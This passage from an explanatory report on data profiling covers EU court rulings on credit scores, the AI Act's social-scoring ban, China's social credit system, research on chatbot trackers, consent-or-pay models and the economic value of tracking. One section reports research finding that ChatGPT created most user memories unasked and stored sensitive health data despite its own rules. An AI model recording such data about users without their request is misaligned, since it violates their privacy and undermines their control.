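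The EU's Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023, that this rule can apply to credit bureaus. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which told the applicant the score and roughly how its method worked but kept the weights as a business secret. Credit bureaus had argued that the rule did not cover them because the lender makes the decision and the bureau only supplies a number. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the court disagreed, finding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

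The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The ruling leaves less extreme cases open. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its line clearly relies on the score, but this is much less obvious if it refuses 60 of them after an employee has looked at their payslips.

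A second ruling, on February 27, 2025, addressed what explanation a person is owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

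Suppose a bureau starts everyone at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and adds 10 for each year at the current address. A phone company that requires 580 points would refuse a customer who missed one payment and moved a year ago, because she has 570. Under the ruling, the bureau could tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 40 points and that another year at her address would have been enough. She could then check whether she had really missed the payment, but she could not force the bureau to stop counting house moves. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed would go further by requiring the bureau to justify counting house moves at all.

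### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act prohibits some scores outright. Its ban on social scoring, Article 5(1)(c), has applied since February 2, 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidance on the ban in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidance is not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

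The ban covers both companies and governments, whether they sell a scoring system or use one. It applies only when all of the following are true.

**An AI system evaluates or classifies people.** The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. The system's output must play a sufficiently important part in the final decision, but the system need not make that decision alone. A score that one company produces and another uses can also qualify.

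**The evaluation covers a period of time.** A single rating from one situation generally falls outside the ban. The Commission's example of a system that meets this condition uses cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to collect data over time and judge which residents might try to leave.

**It uses social behaviour or personal characteristics.** Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules. The characteristics can be known, inferred or predicted. Dana's age would be known if she gave it when she signed up. Her late-night gambling would be inferred, and her likelihood of missing a payment would be predicted.

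**The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment.** Singling a person out for an extra fraud inspection would be enough, even if she suffers no loss.

**The treatment happens in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate.** Either is enough. The Commission's example of an unrelated context is a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from people's behaviour on social platforms or their spouse's nationality. Its example of disproportionate treatment is a town that withdraws benefits from residents whose scores fell because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

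Many ordinary scores remain lawful. The Commission lists credit scoring, fraud detection and car insurance that monitors driving, provided that the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate. Targeted advertising is also outside the ban if it uses relevant data, complies with other EU laws and doesn't lead to disproportionately bad treatment. The Commission gives "exploitative and unfair differential pricing" as an example of such treatment, so a personalised price could be banned even though the advertisement showing it would not be. If an authority investigates, the companies that supply and use the system must show that it is legitimate.

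### A lender, an insurer and a landlord

It is easier to tell whether the ban on social scoring applies to a lender that scores people on how they repaid earlier loans than to a life insurer that looks at customers' leisure spending or a landlord who uses software to analyse a tenant's posts.

| | Lender, repayment history | Insurer, leisure spending | Landlord, tenant's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
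| **Evaluation over time** | Yes, years of payments | Yes, months of card purchases | Usually, because posts go back years |
| **Behaviour or characteristics** | Yes, paying debts | Yes, spending habits | Yes, and traits inferred from the posts |
| **Worse treatment** | Refusal or a higher rate | Refusal or a higher premium | Refusal |
| **Unrelated context** | No | Yes, unless the spending bears on the risk | Usually |
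| **Likely result** | Lawful if proportionate | Banned in most cases | Probably banned |

The insurer's case closely resembles an example in the Commission's guidelines, in which a life insurer obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and an AI system uses it to recommend refusing cover or charging higher premiums. The guidelines include no example of a private landlord. The closest is a government system that rates citizens on their social life, online activity and purchases, and makes it harder for those with low scores to rent a flat.

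"Unrelated" could mean that the data do not help to predict the outcome, or that people would not expect anyone to use the data for this purpose. Under the first meaning, the German shop could use its customers' email providers to judge their credit, because the email provider does help to predict who pays. But the condition would then cover hardly any commercial scores, because companies have little reason to pay for data that predict nothing. Under the second meaning, a life insurer might have to ignore weekly cigarette purchases, although smoking shortens lives. The Commission's wording supports both readings, because it refers to data with "no apparent connection or relevance" but also notes that such scoring usually goes against people's reasonable expectations.

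EU consumer credit law requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances. It forbids them to use special-category data or information from social networks. A lender could not use Dana's gambling videos, however well they predicted missed payments. The guidelines cite no comparable list of permitted data for landlords.

The AI Act's proportionality test is also unclear. Suppose a bank charges an applicant half a percentage point more on a €200,000 mortgage, or about €1,000 in the first year, because she once forgot to pay a €20 phone bill. The bank may have good evidence that people who miss small bills default more often, so the extra charge may match the risk. But the Act compares the treatment with the gravity of what she did, which was trivial. If a court took that comparison literally, it could prohibit a statistically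 fair price.

Rewards raise a similar problem. An insurer that charges €50 a month and gives gym members €10 off charges everyone the same as if its price were €40 with a €10 surcharge for non-members. The Commission accepts that rewarding some people can amount to treating others worse. Yet it allows an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, partly because everyone else can still use the normal process. A gym discount falls somewhere between these two cases.

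Whether the ban applies also depends on how the landlord judges the applicant. If he reads the posts himself and decides that he dislikes her, it doesn't apply, because no AI system has scored her. It probably does apply if he pastes three years of posts into a chatbot and asks it to rate her reliability from 1 to 10. But if she boasts in the posts about wrecking her last flat, he can argue that they concern housing even though she wrote them for her friends.

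### What China's system does

Scholars who read China's social credit regulations describe a system unlike the government one in the Commission's example. Vincent Brussee's book *Social Credit* (2023) describes a patchwork of databases and local schemes, much of it run on ordinary record-keeping. An earlier study by Katja Drinhausen and Brussee for MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that companies were the system's main target. Jeremy Daum, of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, has argued for years that China does not give every citizen a single national score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, although that is a popular picture of the system.

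China's central government set out a plan for its social credit system in 2014. The system aimed to make people and firms keep their promises and obey the law, in a country where many got away with unpaid debts, unsafe food and fraud. Every company has a "social credit code", an identification number, not a rating. Regulators attach licences, penalties and inspection results to it. Some agencies also grade companies in their own field. The tax authority, for example, grades firms from A to D and checks those with a D more closely.

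The part that affects individuals most is a set of blacklists. The Supreme People's Court has run the best known one since 2013. It lists people who have failed to obey a court judgment, often an order to pay a debt, and had about 8.5 million people on it by late 2023. They can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, and the court publishes their names. The journalist Liu Hu could not book a flight because a court had put him on the list after he lost a defamation case. The list can therefore seriously harm a critic of officials without giving anyone a score.

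Some Chinese cities experimented with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started its residents at 1,000 and added or subtracted points for conduct such as volunteering and traffic offences. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use such scores to reward people but not to punish them. Foreign media confused the state's social credit plan with Sesame Credit, a voluntary score from 350 to 950. Ant, a company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015, and users could get benefits such as bicycle rental without a deposit.

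Europe's ban on social scoring would probably not cover the court's blacklist, because a clerk can add a debtor under a fixed rule without any AI system evaluating him. If software had evaluated residents in Rongcheng, the ban would fit that scheme better, since points for volunteering could affect how they were treated in other areas.

### Whether anyone has enforced the ban

No authority appears to have enforced the European ban on social scoring by early December 2026, although national authorities have had the power to do so since August 2, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing in 2026, knew of no enforcement action. That October, attention turned to a different part of the law, judging by the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

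Denmark has come closest to enforcing the ban on social scoring. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices by September 2026, including some in telemarketing, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The agency's remit includes social scoring, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, but it also includes manipulation and the reading of employees' emotions, so the inspections are not evidence that the agency has acted against a social score.

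Part of the delay is administrative. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the ban on AI "nudification" that took effect on December 2.

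Credit scores not covered by the ban count as high-risk under the AI Act, so banks will have to manage the scores' risks and ensure human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). From December 2, 2027, banks and insurers must assess how their scoring systems affect people's fundamental rights, according to Rijo (*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026).

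Older laws have already dealt with government systems similar to those the ban describes. The Dutch tax administration kept a list of suspected fraudsters, using information from its own records, other authorities and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the list had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose, and in 2022 it fined the administration €3.7 million under the GDPR. Poland abandoned a system that sorted unemployed people into categories after its constitutional court ruled against it. The SCHUFA ruling has so far been the most effective legal tool against private scores, because a person refused a loan can rely on it without waiting for a regulator to act.

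## Whether consent and user controls protect people

The SCHUFA ruling helps people after a score has counted against them. Defenders of the exchange think few people should need such help, because anyone who dislikes profiling can refuse it, switch it off or pay for a service without it. In the gambling case, the Court of Appeal looked at how the bookmaker had asked for consent and whether the choice was real. In 2026, several research teams measured parts of what happens to data like Dana's after a person makes a choice.

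### What refusing cookies stops

EU law requires websites to ask before using cookies or similar identifiers that the service doesn't need, so European visitors see a banner with buttons to accept or reject them. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid tested how much this choice matters on nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their paper, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, reports that all nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also passed on details of the conversation, such as its web address, its title, the user's words or a screenshot.

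Rejecting optional cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active in tests that a team ran on AI chatbots in Spain in May 2026, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). The team typed questions about health and repeated the sessions after ignoring the consent banner, after rejecting optional cookies and after accepting everything. The percentage seems to refer to 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services that the team counted on the websites. The 26 include OneTrust, which supplies consent banners and has to load before anyone can reject anything, so the percentage somewhat understates the effect of refusing.

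*KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news article on the paper, reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after the user clicked "reject". It also reports that five websites sent the addresses of conversations to trackers, three of them without consent.

The effect of refusing varies a lot between services. LeakyLM, a report that the same team published in May, goes through four of them:

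| Service | What stopped when the user rejected cookies | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Meta's pixel, the monitoring service Datadog, and forwarding to eleven advertising and marketing platforms | Intercom, a customer-support tool, received the user's email address and the chat's web address |
| Grok | Transfers to Meta and TikTok | Google Analytics received the chat's web address and title |
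| ChatGPT | Nothing that the team observed | Google Analytics received the chat's web address and title, from free signed-in accounts |
| Perplexity | Nothing that the team observed | Datadog received the user's email address and a chat address containing the start of the question |

A chat's web address can expose the whole conversation if the service lets anyone with the link open it. On ChatGPT and Claude, only the owner can open a chat from its address unless the owner has shared it. Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the link, and the researchers found this was still the case in September. Any company that received the address of such a chat could have read the conversation.

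The researchers have no evidence that any tracker read the conversations. They planted test links in Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries, but couldn't tell from the visits who sent them or why. In *LeakyLM*, the critic ndurner argues that the May report overstated its findings, since only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have exposed whole conversations. That criticism is fair about reading chats, but an advertiser doesn't need to read a chat if it receives the title "Help with gambling debts" along with an identifier for the person who wrote it.

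Dana could install an ad blocker, but it is a poor substitute for a working reject button. A blocker can't stop a company from sending data from its own servers, as Claude and Grok do with some events once a user accepts cookies. Refusing cookies on one website also doesn't affect those a tracker set on another. If Dana accepted cookies at a shoe shop last month, her browser may send the same tracker its old cookie when she opens a news site, before she has responded to that site's banner.

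The IMDEA team analysed each combination of settings only once, in one country, and the services keep changing. Perplexity, for example, removed Meta's pixel in April 2026, shortly after a lawsuit in the United States.

### What people agree to when they accept

For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues at Stony Brook University in New York tested 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026, accessing them from the eastern United States and accepting every cookie request. Twenty-five were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Because the team never refused cookies, the study did not measure how many platforms ignore a refusal.

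Most of these leaks come from ordinary web-analytics code running on chatbot pages. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot how to pay off a gambling debt. The chatbot summarises her question in a short title so that she can find the chat again in the sidebar, and it also uses that title for the web page. An analytics tool records the page's title each time someone opens it, so the same code that would collect "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website collects a summary of Dana's problem.

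The team examined nine of the general chatbots more closely to see which actions triggered a leak. Six sent the title or the question as soon as the user submitted it. All nine sent the title when the user went back to an earlier chat, so an audit that stopped after one question would have missed three of them.

A title on its own may not identify anyone, but trackers often receive the user's email address too. On 15 of the 21 platforms, a single company received both the email address and something from the conversation. Sometimes the address was hashed, but as with audience lists, a company that already knows the address can still match it. One health chatbot transmitted a message that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". Legal chatbots passed on questions about the user's immigration status.

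These leaks are a problem for anyone who relies on consent, because consent has to be informed. Bekos and colleagues found that the leaking platforms' privacy notices mentioned page views and clicks but did not explain that on a chatbot a page view can include the subject of the conversation. Several platforms stated that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising while advertising pixels on their pages were collecting conversation titles. The researchers suspect that the companies had not fully understood what data the code they installed would collect. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it, and ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before the paper was finished. Platforms can fix the problem in their own settings, but users cannot learn about it from the consent banner.

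### Private chats and paid accounts

Some chatbots offer private or temporary chats, somewhat like a browser's incognito mode. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues at the University of California, Davis typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and searched the resulting traffic for the question, the chat's address and the user's identity (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). In normal chats, 17 of the 20 sent information to at least one outside company. Seven offered a private mode, and the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity reach any outside company in private chats.

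That is the best result for any control in these studies. The companies don't advertise it, and what they tell users about private chats mostly concerns storage, training and personalisation. But Jazlan and colleagues began recording only when the private session started, so they would have missed anything a tracker collected as the user signed in. They asked only one question in each private session, and they counted a company's own domains separately, so Gemini's traffic to Google did not count as exposure to an outsider. LeakyLM reports that incognito modes did not prevent the transfers it describes. The two teams' different recording methods may explain the disagreement, and a longer test that recorded the whole visit could check this.

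Paying for an account doesn't give the same protection. The IMDEA team found no clear difference in tracking between free and paid accounts across the nine services. ChatGPT was a partial exception in May, when it sent chat titles to Google Analytics only from free accounts. In general, subscribers pay to stop seeing advertisements, but their data can still go to companies that use it to advertise elsewhere.

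Some kinds of profiling come with no option to refuse. When Meta announced that conversations with Meta AI would shape people's feeds and advertisements, it offered no setting to prevent this, so people could avoid it only by not using the assistant. The launch excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea.

### Memories nobody asked for

ChatGPT can save notes about a user, called memories, and use them in later conversations. OpenAI lets users view and delete these memories, and tells them on its help pages that they are in control of what ChatGPT remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined who initiates these memories. Eighty regular ChatGPT users in Europe and the United States requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five of them had memories, 2,050 in total.

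Only 84 of the memories, about 4%, followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they will have missed some requests worded differently. Even if they missed half, ChatGPT would have started more than 90% of the memories itself. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates.

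This does not break OpenAI's rules, which allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked. But the rules also say it should not save sensitive information unless the user requests it, and ChatGPT seems to follow that rule less well. Using GPT-4o and the GDPR's definitions, Dash and colleagues labelled 7% of the memories as containing special-category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. The labels are rough, since they matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

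GPT-4o compared ChatGPT's memories with each person's full history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, someone asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That was a reasonable guess, but someone buying a present for a nephew could ask the same question. Inferring from a question about debt clinics that the user is in debt would be more serious.

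The study shows that a control over memories achieves little if people have to find the entries before they can object. Dana, for example, can delete a note about her gambling only after ChatGPT has written it and she has found it. The study did not examine advertising, so it doesn't show that memories affect which advertisements people see.

### The switches in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has separate settings for model training, memory and personalised advertising. The advertising setting controls the use of past chats but not of the current one. A user who turns off training to stop OpenAI from using her chats therefore doesn't change the advertisements she sees.

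*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy professionals, notes that personalisation was on by default when OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States. OpenAI then also let people on the free plan turn advertisements off altogether if they accepted fewer messages a day.

OpenAI publishes a separate privacy policy for European users and varies its use of past chats for advertising by country, so the default setting in Germany may differ from the American one. Whatever the settings, the GDPR gives everyone in the EU the right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. Unlike most objections under the GDPR, this one requires no reason, and the company must stop without weighing the objection against its own interests.

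Deleting a conversation does not always remove all of its data. The IAPP article reports that chats reviewed by humans can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. One company's safety software scores conversations, and the company may keep those scores for seven years.

### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to choose between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Critics call this "consent or pay", or "pay or okay". Meta relied on a July 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which accepted that a company could offer people who refuse tracking an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

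The dispute is over whether someone who agrees to profiling to avoid a monthly charge has freely consented. Meta argues that newspapers sell subscriptions on similar terms and that nobody is entitled to a free social network. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that in most cases large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between paying and agreeing to profiling. It suggested also offering a free version with advertisements that use less personal data or none.

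The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine people's data across services, and to offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under this law because, from March to November 2024, its choice between consenting and paying included no such alternative. Meta disputed the decision and compared the fine to a tariff on an American company.

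Meta had already changed its offer in November 2024, cutting the subscription to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on phones. It also added a free option with "less personalized ads", which it selects mainly from what the person is looking at in that session and from details such as age, gender and location. Some of these ads can't be skipped for a few seconds. The Commission continued to examine whether this was enough. In December 2025 it announced that Meta would give EU users a new choice from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

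Offering a middle option, advertising without tracking, changes what people choose. Digital Watch's *Noyb study points to demand for tracking-free option* describes research commissioned by noyb, an Austrian campaign group that has brought many complaints against Meta. Most participants consented to tracking when the only alternative was to pay, but most preferred advertising without tracking when it was offered. noyb has a stake in the answer, and people in a survey are not spending real money. Still, the results are what one would expect if most people mildly dislike tracking but dislike paying even more.

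Fees for avoiding tracking also add up. Someone who paid €6 a month to each of ten services would spend €720 a year. Dana, whom the platform has marked as possibly short of money, is among the people least able to pay to avoid advertisements aimed at people with little money.

### What people accept when they see the inferences

People can't judge an inference they never see. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads someone's exported ChatGPT history and displays conclusions a language model could draw from it. For instance, an email asking for sick leave might suggest that the writer feels under pressure at work. Eighteen regular users rated 215 such inferences about themselves.

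The 18 participants were on average more curious than distressed about the inferences drawn from their chats, which is a point in favour of the companies. But most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or distorted or because it was right and they didn't want the system to know. They were generally content for OpenAI to use the inferences to improve its answers, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the same inferences. A single "accept" button can't express this preference, because it covers both uses. The sample is too small to estimate how common these views are, and all the participants had volunteered to let researchers' software go through their chats.

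A larger study tested whether the experience makes people more careful. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson put more than 250 people on a simulated social network of invented users, without revealing the purpose. Participants posted, commented and liked things for a few minutes, and the researchers then offered them each a profile that GPT-4o had written from that activity. The profiles were often accurate, even for people who described themselves as protective of their data, and were more accurate for more active participants. A majority said they would think more carefully in future about what they reveal online. The researchers recorded that intention at the end of the session, when it was likely to be strongest, and did not check what people did a month later.

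### Rewriting text to remove clues

People who want to keep using a service can try to reveal less about themselves. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested how well people do this by hand. Participants read texts, estimated what a language model could infer about the writer, and rewrote the texts to prevent those inferences. They judged the risk fairly well for location and relationship status, but consistently missed clues to the writer's occupation and did no better than chance on the other attributes.

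People trying to hide personal details in their writing usually paraphrased, which hardly helped, probably because a model does not depend on the exact words. Someone who changes "I'm stuck at the hook turn again" to "that hook turn is holding me up again" still reveals that she is in Melbourne. Leaving the detail out, making it more general or adding ambiguity worked better, but fewer people did this.

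The participants' rewrites blocked inferences moderately better than Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in a prompt and helps to replace them. ChatGPT did far better than the participants. When either tool did block an inference, it kept more of the original meaning than the participants' rewrites did. But someone who asks ChatGPT to disguise a message has to show it the message first. That is fine for a message she plans to post on a public forum, but it doesn't help if she wants to hide the information from OpenAI.

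Dash and colleagues tried to solve this by training models that anyone can download and run without sending the text elsewhere. The models turn a personal question into an impersonal one before it reaches ChatGPT. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" By their measure, more than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the person. The models have 20 billion parameters or more, which is too many for most people's laptops.

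The rewritten question keeps Dana from being recorded in memory as a cannabis user. It still reveals the subject, which is all an advertising system needs to match advertisements to the current conversation. Asking impersonally would also get her less useful advice, since advice on quitting depends on how much someone smokes and what they have tried. For the most sensitive questions, a private chat probably protects better against outside trackers and takes less effort.

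### Do people who ignore the controls not mind?

Companies and their trade associations often reply that the controls exist and most people don't use them. They argue that people say in surveys that they care about privacy, but show by their behaviour that they would rather have the service. Some of this must be true. The ChatGPT users who were mostly curious about their profiles were sincere, and many people prefer advertisements that are relevant to them.

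The number of people who use a privacy control depends heavily on its design. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed millions of choices that visitors to thousands of websites made on consent banners. More than 60% did not consent when the banner had a button that rejected everything in one click. When refusing took more than one click, about 90% consented. The extra effort, rather than indifference to privacy, explains the difference. If 60 of 100 visitors would refuse with one click but only 10 would go through a second screen to do so, then 50 of the 90 who consent on the second design do so because of the extra click. The site's records can't distinguish them from the other 40.

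Low use of a control might mean that few people mind profiling. It might equally mean that people haven't found the control, are tired of banners, or doubt that it works, a reasonable doubt given the IMDEA results. Usage figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A platform could test whether people want personalised advertising by turning it on for a random half of new users and off for the rest, telling both groups plainly what the setting does, and letting them change it with one tap. If most people in both groups ended up with personalisation on, that would be good evidence that they want it. If nearly everyone kept their initial setting, the settings would mostly reflect the company's choice of default.

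## What would be lost if profiling were limited

When refusing takes one click, most people refuse. A law that made every refusal that easy, and made companies honour it, would cut off much of the data behind profiles like Dana's. Defenders of the exchange expect this to hurt advertisers, websites and users. Researchers have tried to measure these losses, but nearly always by removing data for some people or firms while the rest of the market carried on as before, so their figures may be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that applies to everyone.

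### Advertisers

The largest experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram for a week in the autumn of 2021. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied 70,909 live campaigns by advertisers who wanted sales. Normally, pixels on an advertiser's website report purchases to Meta, which uses the reports to find other likely buyers. The researchers left this process unchanged for a random 5% of each campaign's audience. For another 5%, Meta instead looked for people likely to click, which it can learn without reports from outside its own platforms. The researchers withheld the advertisement from a random tenth of each group to count the customers it added.

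With the purchase reports, the median campaign paid $38.16 for each added customer. At the median loss of effectiveness, that cost would rise to $49.93, or 31% more. On the typical weekly budget of $1,259, an advertiser would gain 25 customers instead of 33. About one campaign in ten would have done better without the reports, possibly because Meta had been finding people who would have bought anyway.

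Ending profiling would probably cost an advertiser more than the 31%, because Meta still used everything people did on its own services, and some of its predictions still relied on data from outside.

The paper concludes that small advertisers lose most, which is true of the number of customers lost but not of the percentage rise in costs. Advertisers who spent less than the median lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 spent, against 3.8 for those who spent more. But the small advertisers had been paying much less per customer, $12.37 against $74.06, and their costs rose by 28%, against 39% for the larger ones. Meta, which employed two of the four researchers at the time, could check the paper for confidential information but could not block it over its findings.

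In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and 80% to 85% of those asked refused. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, followed online shops for the next 18 months. Click rates on Meta campaigns aimed at purchases fell by 37% relative to campaigns aimed at clicks. Shops that depended heavily on Meta lost 39% of their revenue relative to shops that depended on it less, mainly because they won fewer new customers. The paper's later version, accepted by *Management Science*, puts this loss at 8% to 40%, depending on the method.

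Smaller firms suffered most of the damage. They got about 60% of their traffic from Meta's advertising, compared with 30% for large firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*.

These are gaps between two groups of shops, and they can be larger than the actual loss. Suppose two shops each sell 100 pairs of running shoes a month, and after Apple's change ten customers move from the shop that advertises on Instagram to the one that advertises on Google. The first shop now sells 90 pairs and the second 110, so the first is 18% behind, although total sales are unchanged. Pandemic restrictions were also easing in many countries in 2021, which would have widened the gap if it hurt young online brands more than established shops. The Marketing Science Institute, a UCLA entrepreneurship centre and a programme on the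 economics of privacy funded the study, and one of the researchers worked for a company that supplied the data.

### Publishers

Without tracking, publishers (the websites and apps that carry advertisements) can still sell contextual advertising, so their loss depends on how much less it earns than advertising based on tracking.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from two researchers at Google, which earns money from personalised advertising. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, Ravichandran and Korula (2019) switched off personalised advertising for a small random share of visitors over 96 days. These visitors instead saw advertisements based on such things as the subject of the page. The 500 largest publishers earned 52% less from them on average, and news sites earned 62% less.

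Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, reached a very different figure using one week of data, from May 2016, on a large media company's 60 websites. Advertisements sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand views for visitors with a cookie and $0.74 for those without one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the visitors, the cookie added only about 4%, or $0.00008 per advertisement. The 4% comes from an analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives expensive advertisements less weight. Their adjusted averages, $1.02 and $0.93 per thousand views, are about 9% apart. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a charity, supported the work.

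Google chose at random whose data would be missing, so the groups were otherwise alike. Marotta and colleagues had to compare people whose browsers accepted cookies with people whose browsers did not, and many in the second group used Apple's Safari. They gave extra weight to visitors whose cookie status was unusual for their device and location. For example, someone with a 90% chance of having a cookie who had none would count as ten people. This weighting can correct only for differences that the company recorded.

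An analysis can also adjust for too much. This one controlled for features of the advertiser that won each auction, but a cookie affects who wins. Suppose a running shop pays $2 per thousand views when a cookie identifies Dana as a runner, and an insurer wins at $1 when there is no cookie. Comparing running shops only with other running shops would hide much of what the cookie was worth. Ravichandran and Korula raised this kind of objection and noted that the 4% came from a single publisher. Their test is better evidence of what a publisher loses on one untrackable visitor.

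Other estimates fall between the two. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) estimates that advertising prices without tracking were 18% lower on European desktop traffic in 2016 and 23% lower in apps in 2023. Most of the value came from the user identifier and very little from browsing history. An identifier lets an advertiser limit how often someone sees the same advertisement and check whether they later buy. A rule against keeping browsing histories could therefore cost publishers much less than a rule against identifiers, although companies use identifiers to assemble those histories.

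None of these studies followed the market for long after a change, but *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) did. In September 2020, Apple began blocking third-party cookies, which follow people between websites, in every iPhone browser. The study compared what American websites earned per advertisement from iPhone and Android visitors until September 2021. The average website's earnings per advertisement from iPhone visitors fell by 1.2% relative to Android. Larger sites lost more, but the gap had closed by about June 2021. Earnings from desktop visitors, whom advertisers could mostly still track, rose by 3.7% and then fell back.

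The recovery may have happened because advertisers learned to do without the cookies, or because they found other ways to track people, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of settings. Kircher and colleagues think the second explanation is likely. If they are right, publishers kept their income because iPhone users gained little privacy. The study measured the price of each advertisement, not publishers' total revenue.

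ChatGPT's revenue doesn't show how much contextual advertising earns on its own at scale, because some of its advertisements also draw on past chats. It would probably otherwise be the best current evidence.

### Users

Starting in 2013, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make the service worse. In 2022 they offered 53,083 people in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month, and told them that a few, chosen at random, would actually be paid. The median amount users wanted was $31.95 among those without ads and $31.04 among those with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected one of $3.18 or more.

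The result counts against the view that advertising makes Facebook much less pleasant to use, but it does not show that profiling benefits anyone. The study compared profiled advertisements with none at all, and people who saw advertisements valued Facebook no more than people who didn't. A median also gives little information about a minority, such as people with a gambling problem who keep seeing betting offers. Both groups used the same service, because advertising to everyone else was paying for it. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, another had worked there during the research, and the remaining two had received unrestricted gifts from the company.

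Google's test offers some evidence that people prefer personalised advertisements to impersonal ones. Visitors shown impersonal advertisements closed them 21% more often, and more of them complained that they were uninterested or had seen the advertisement before.

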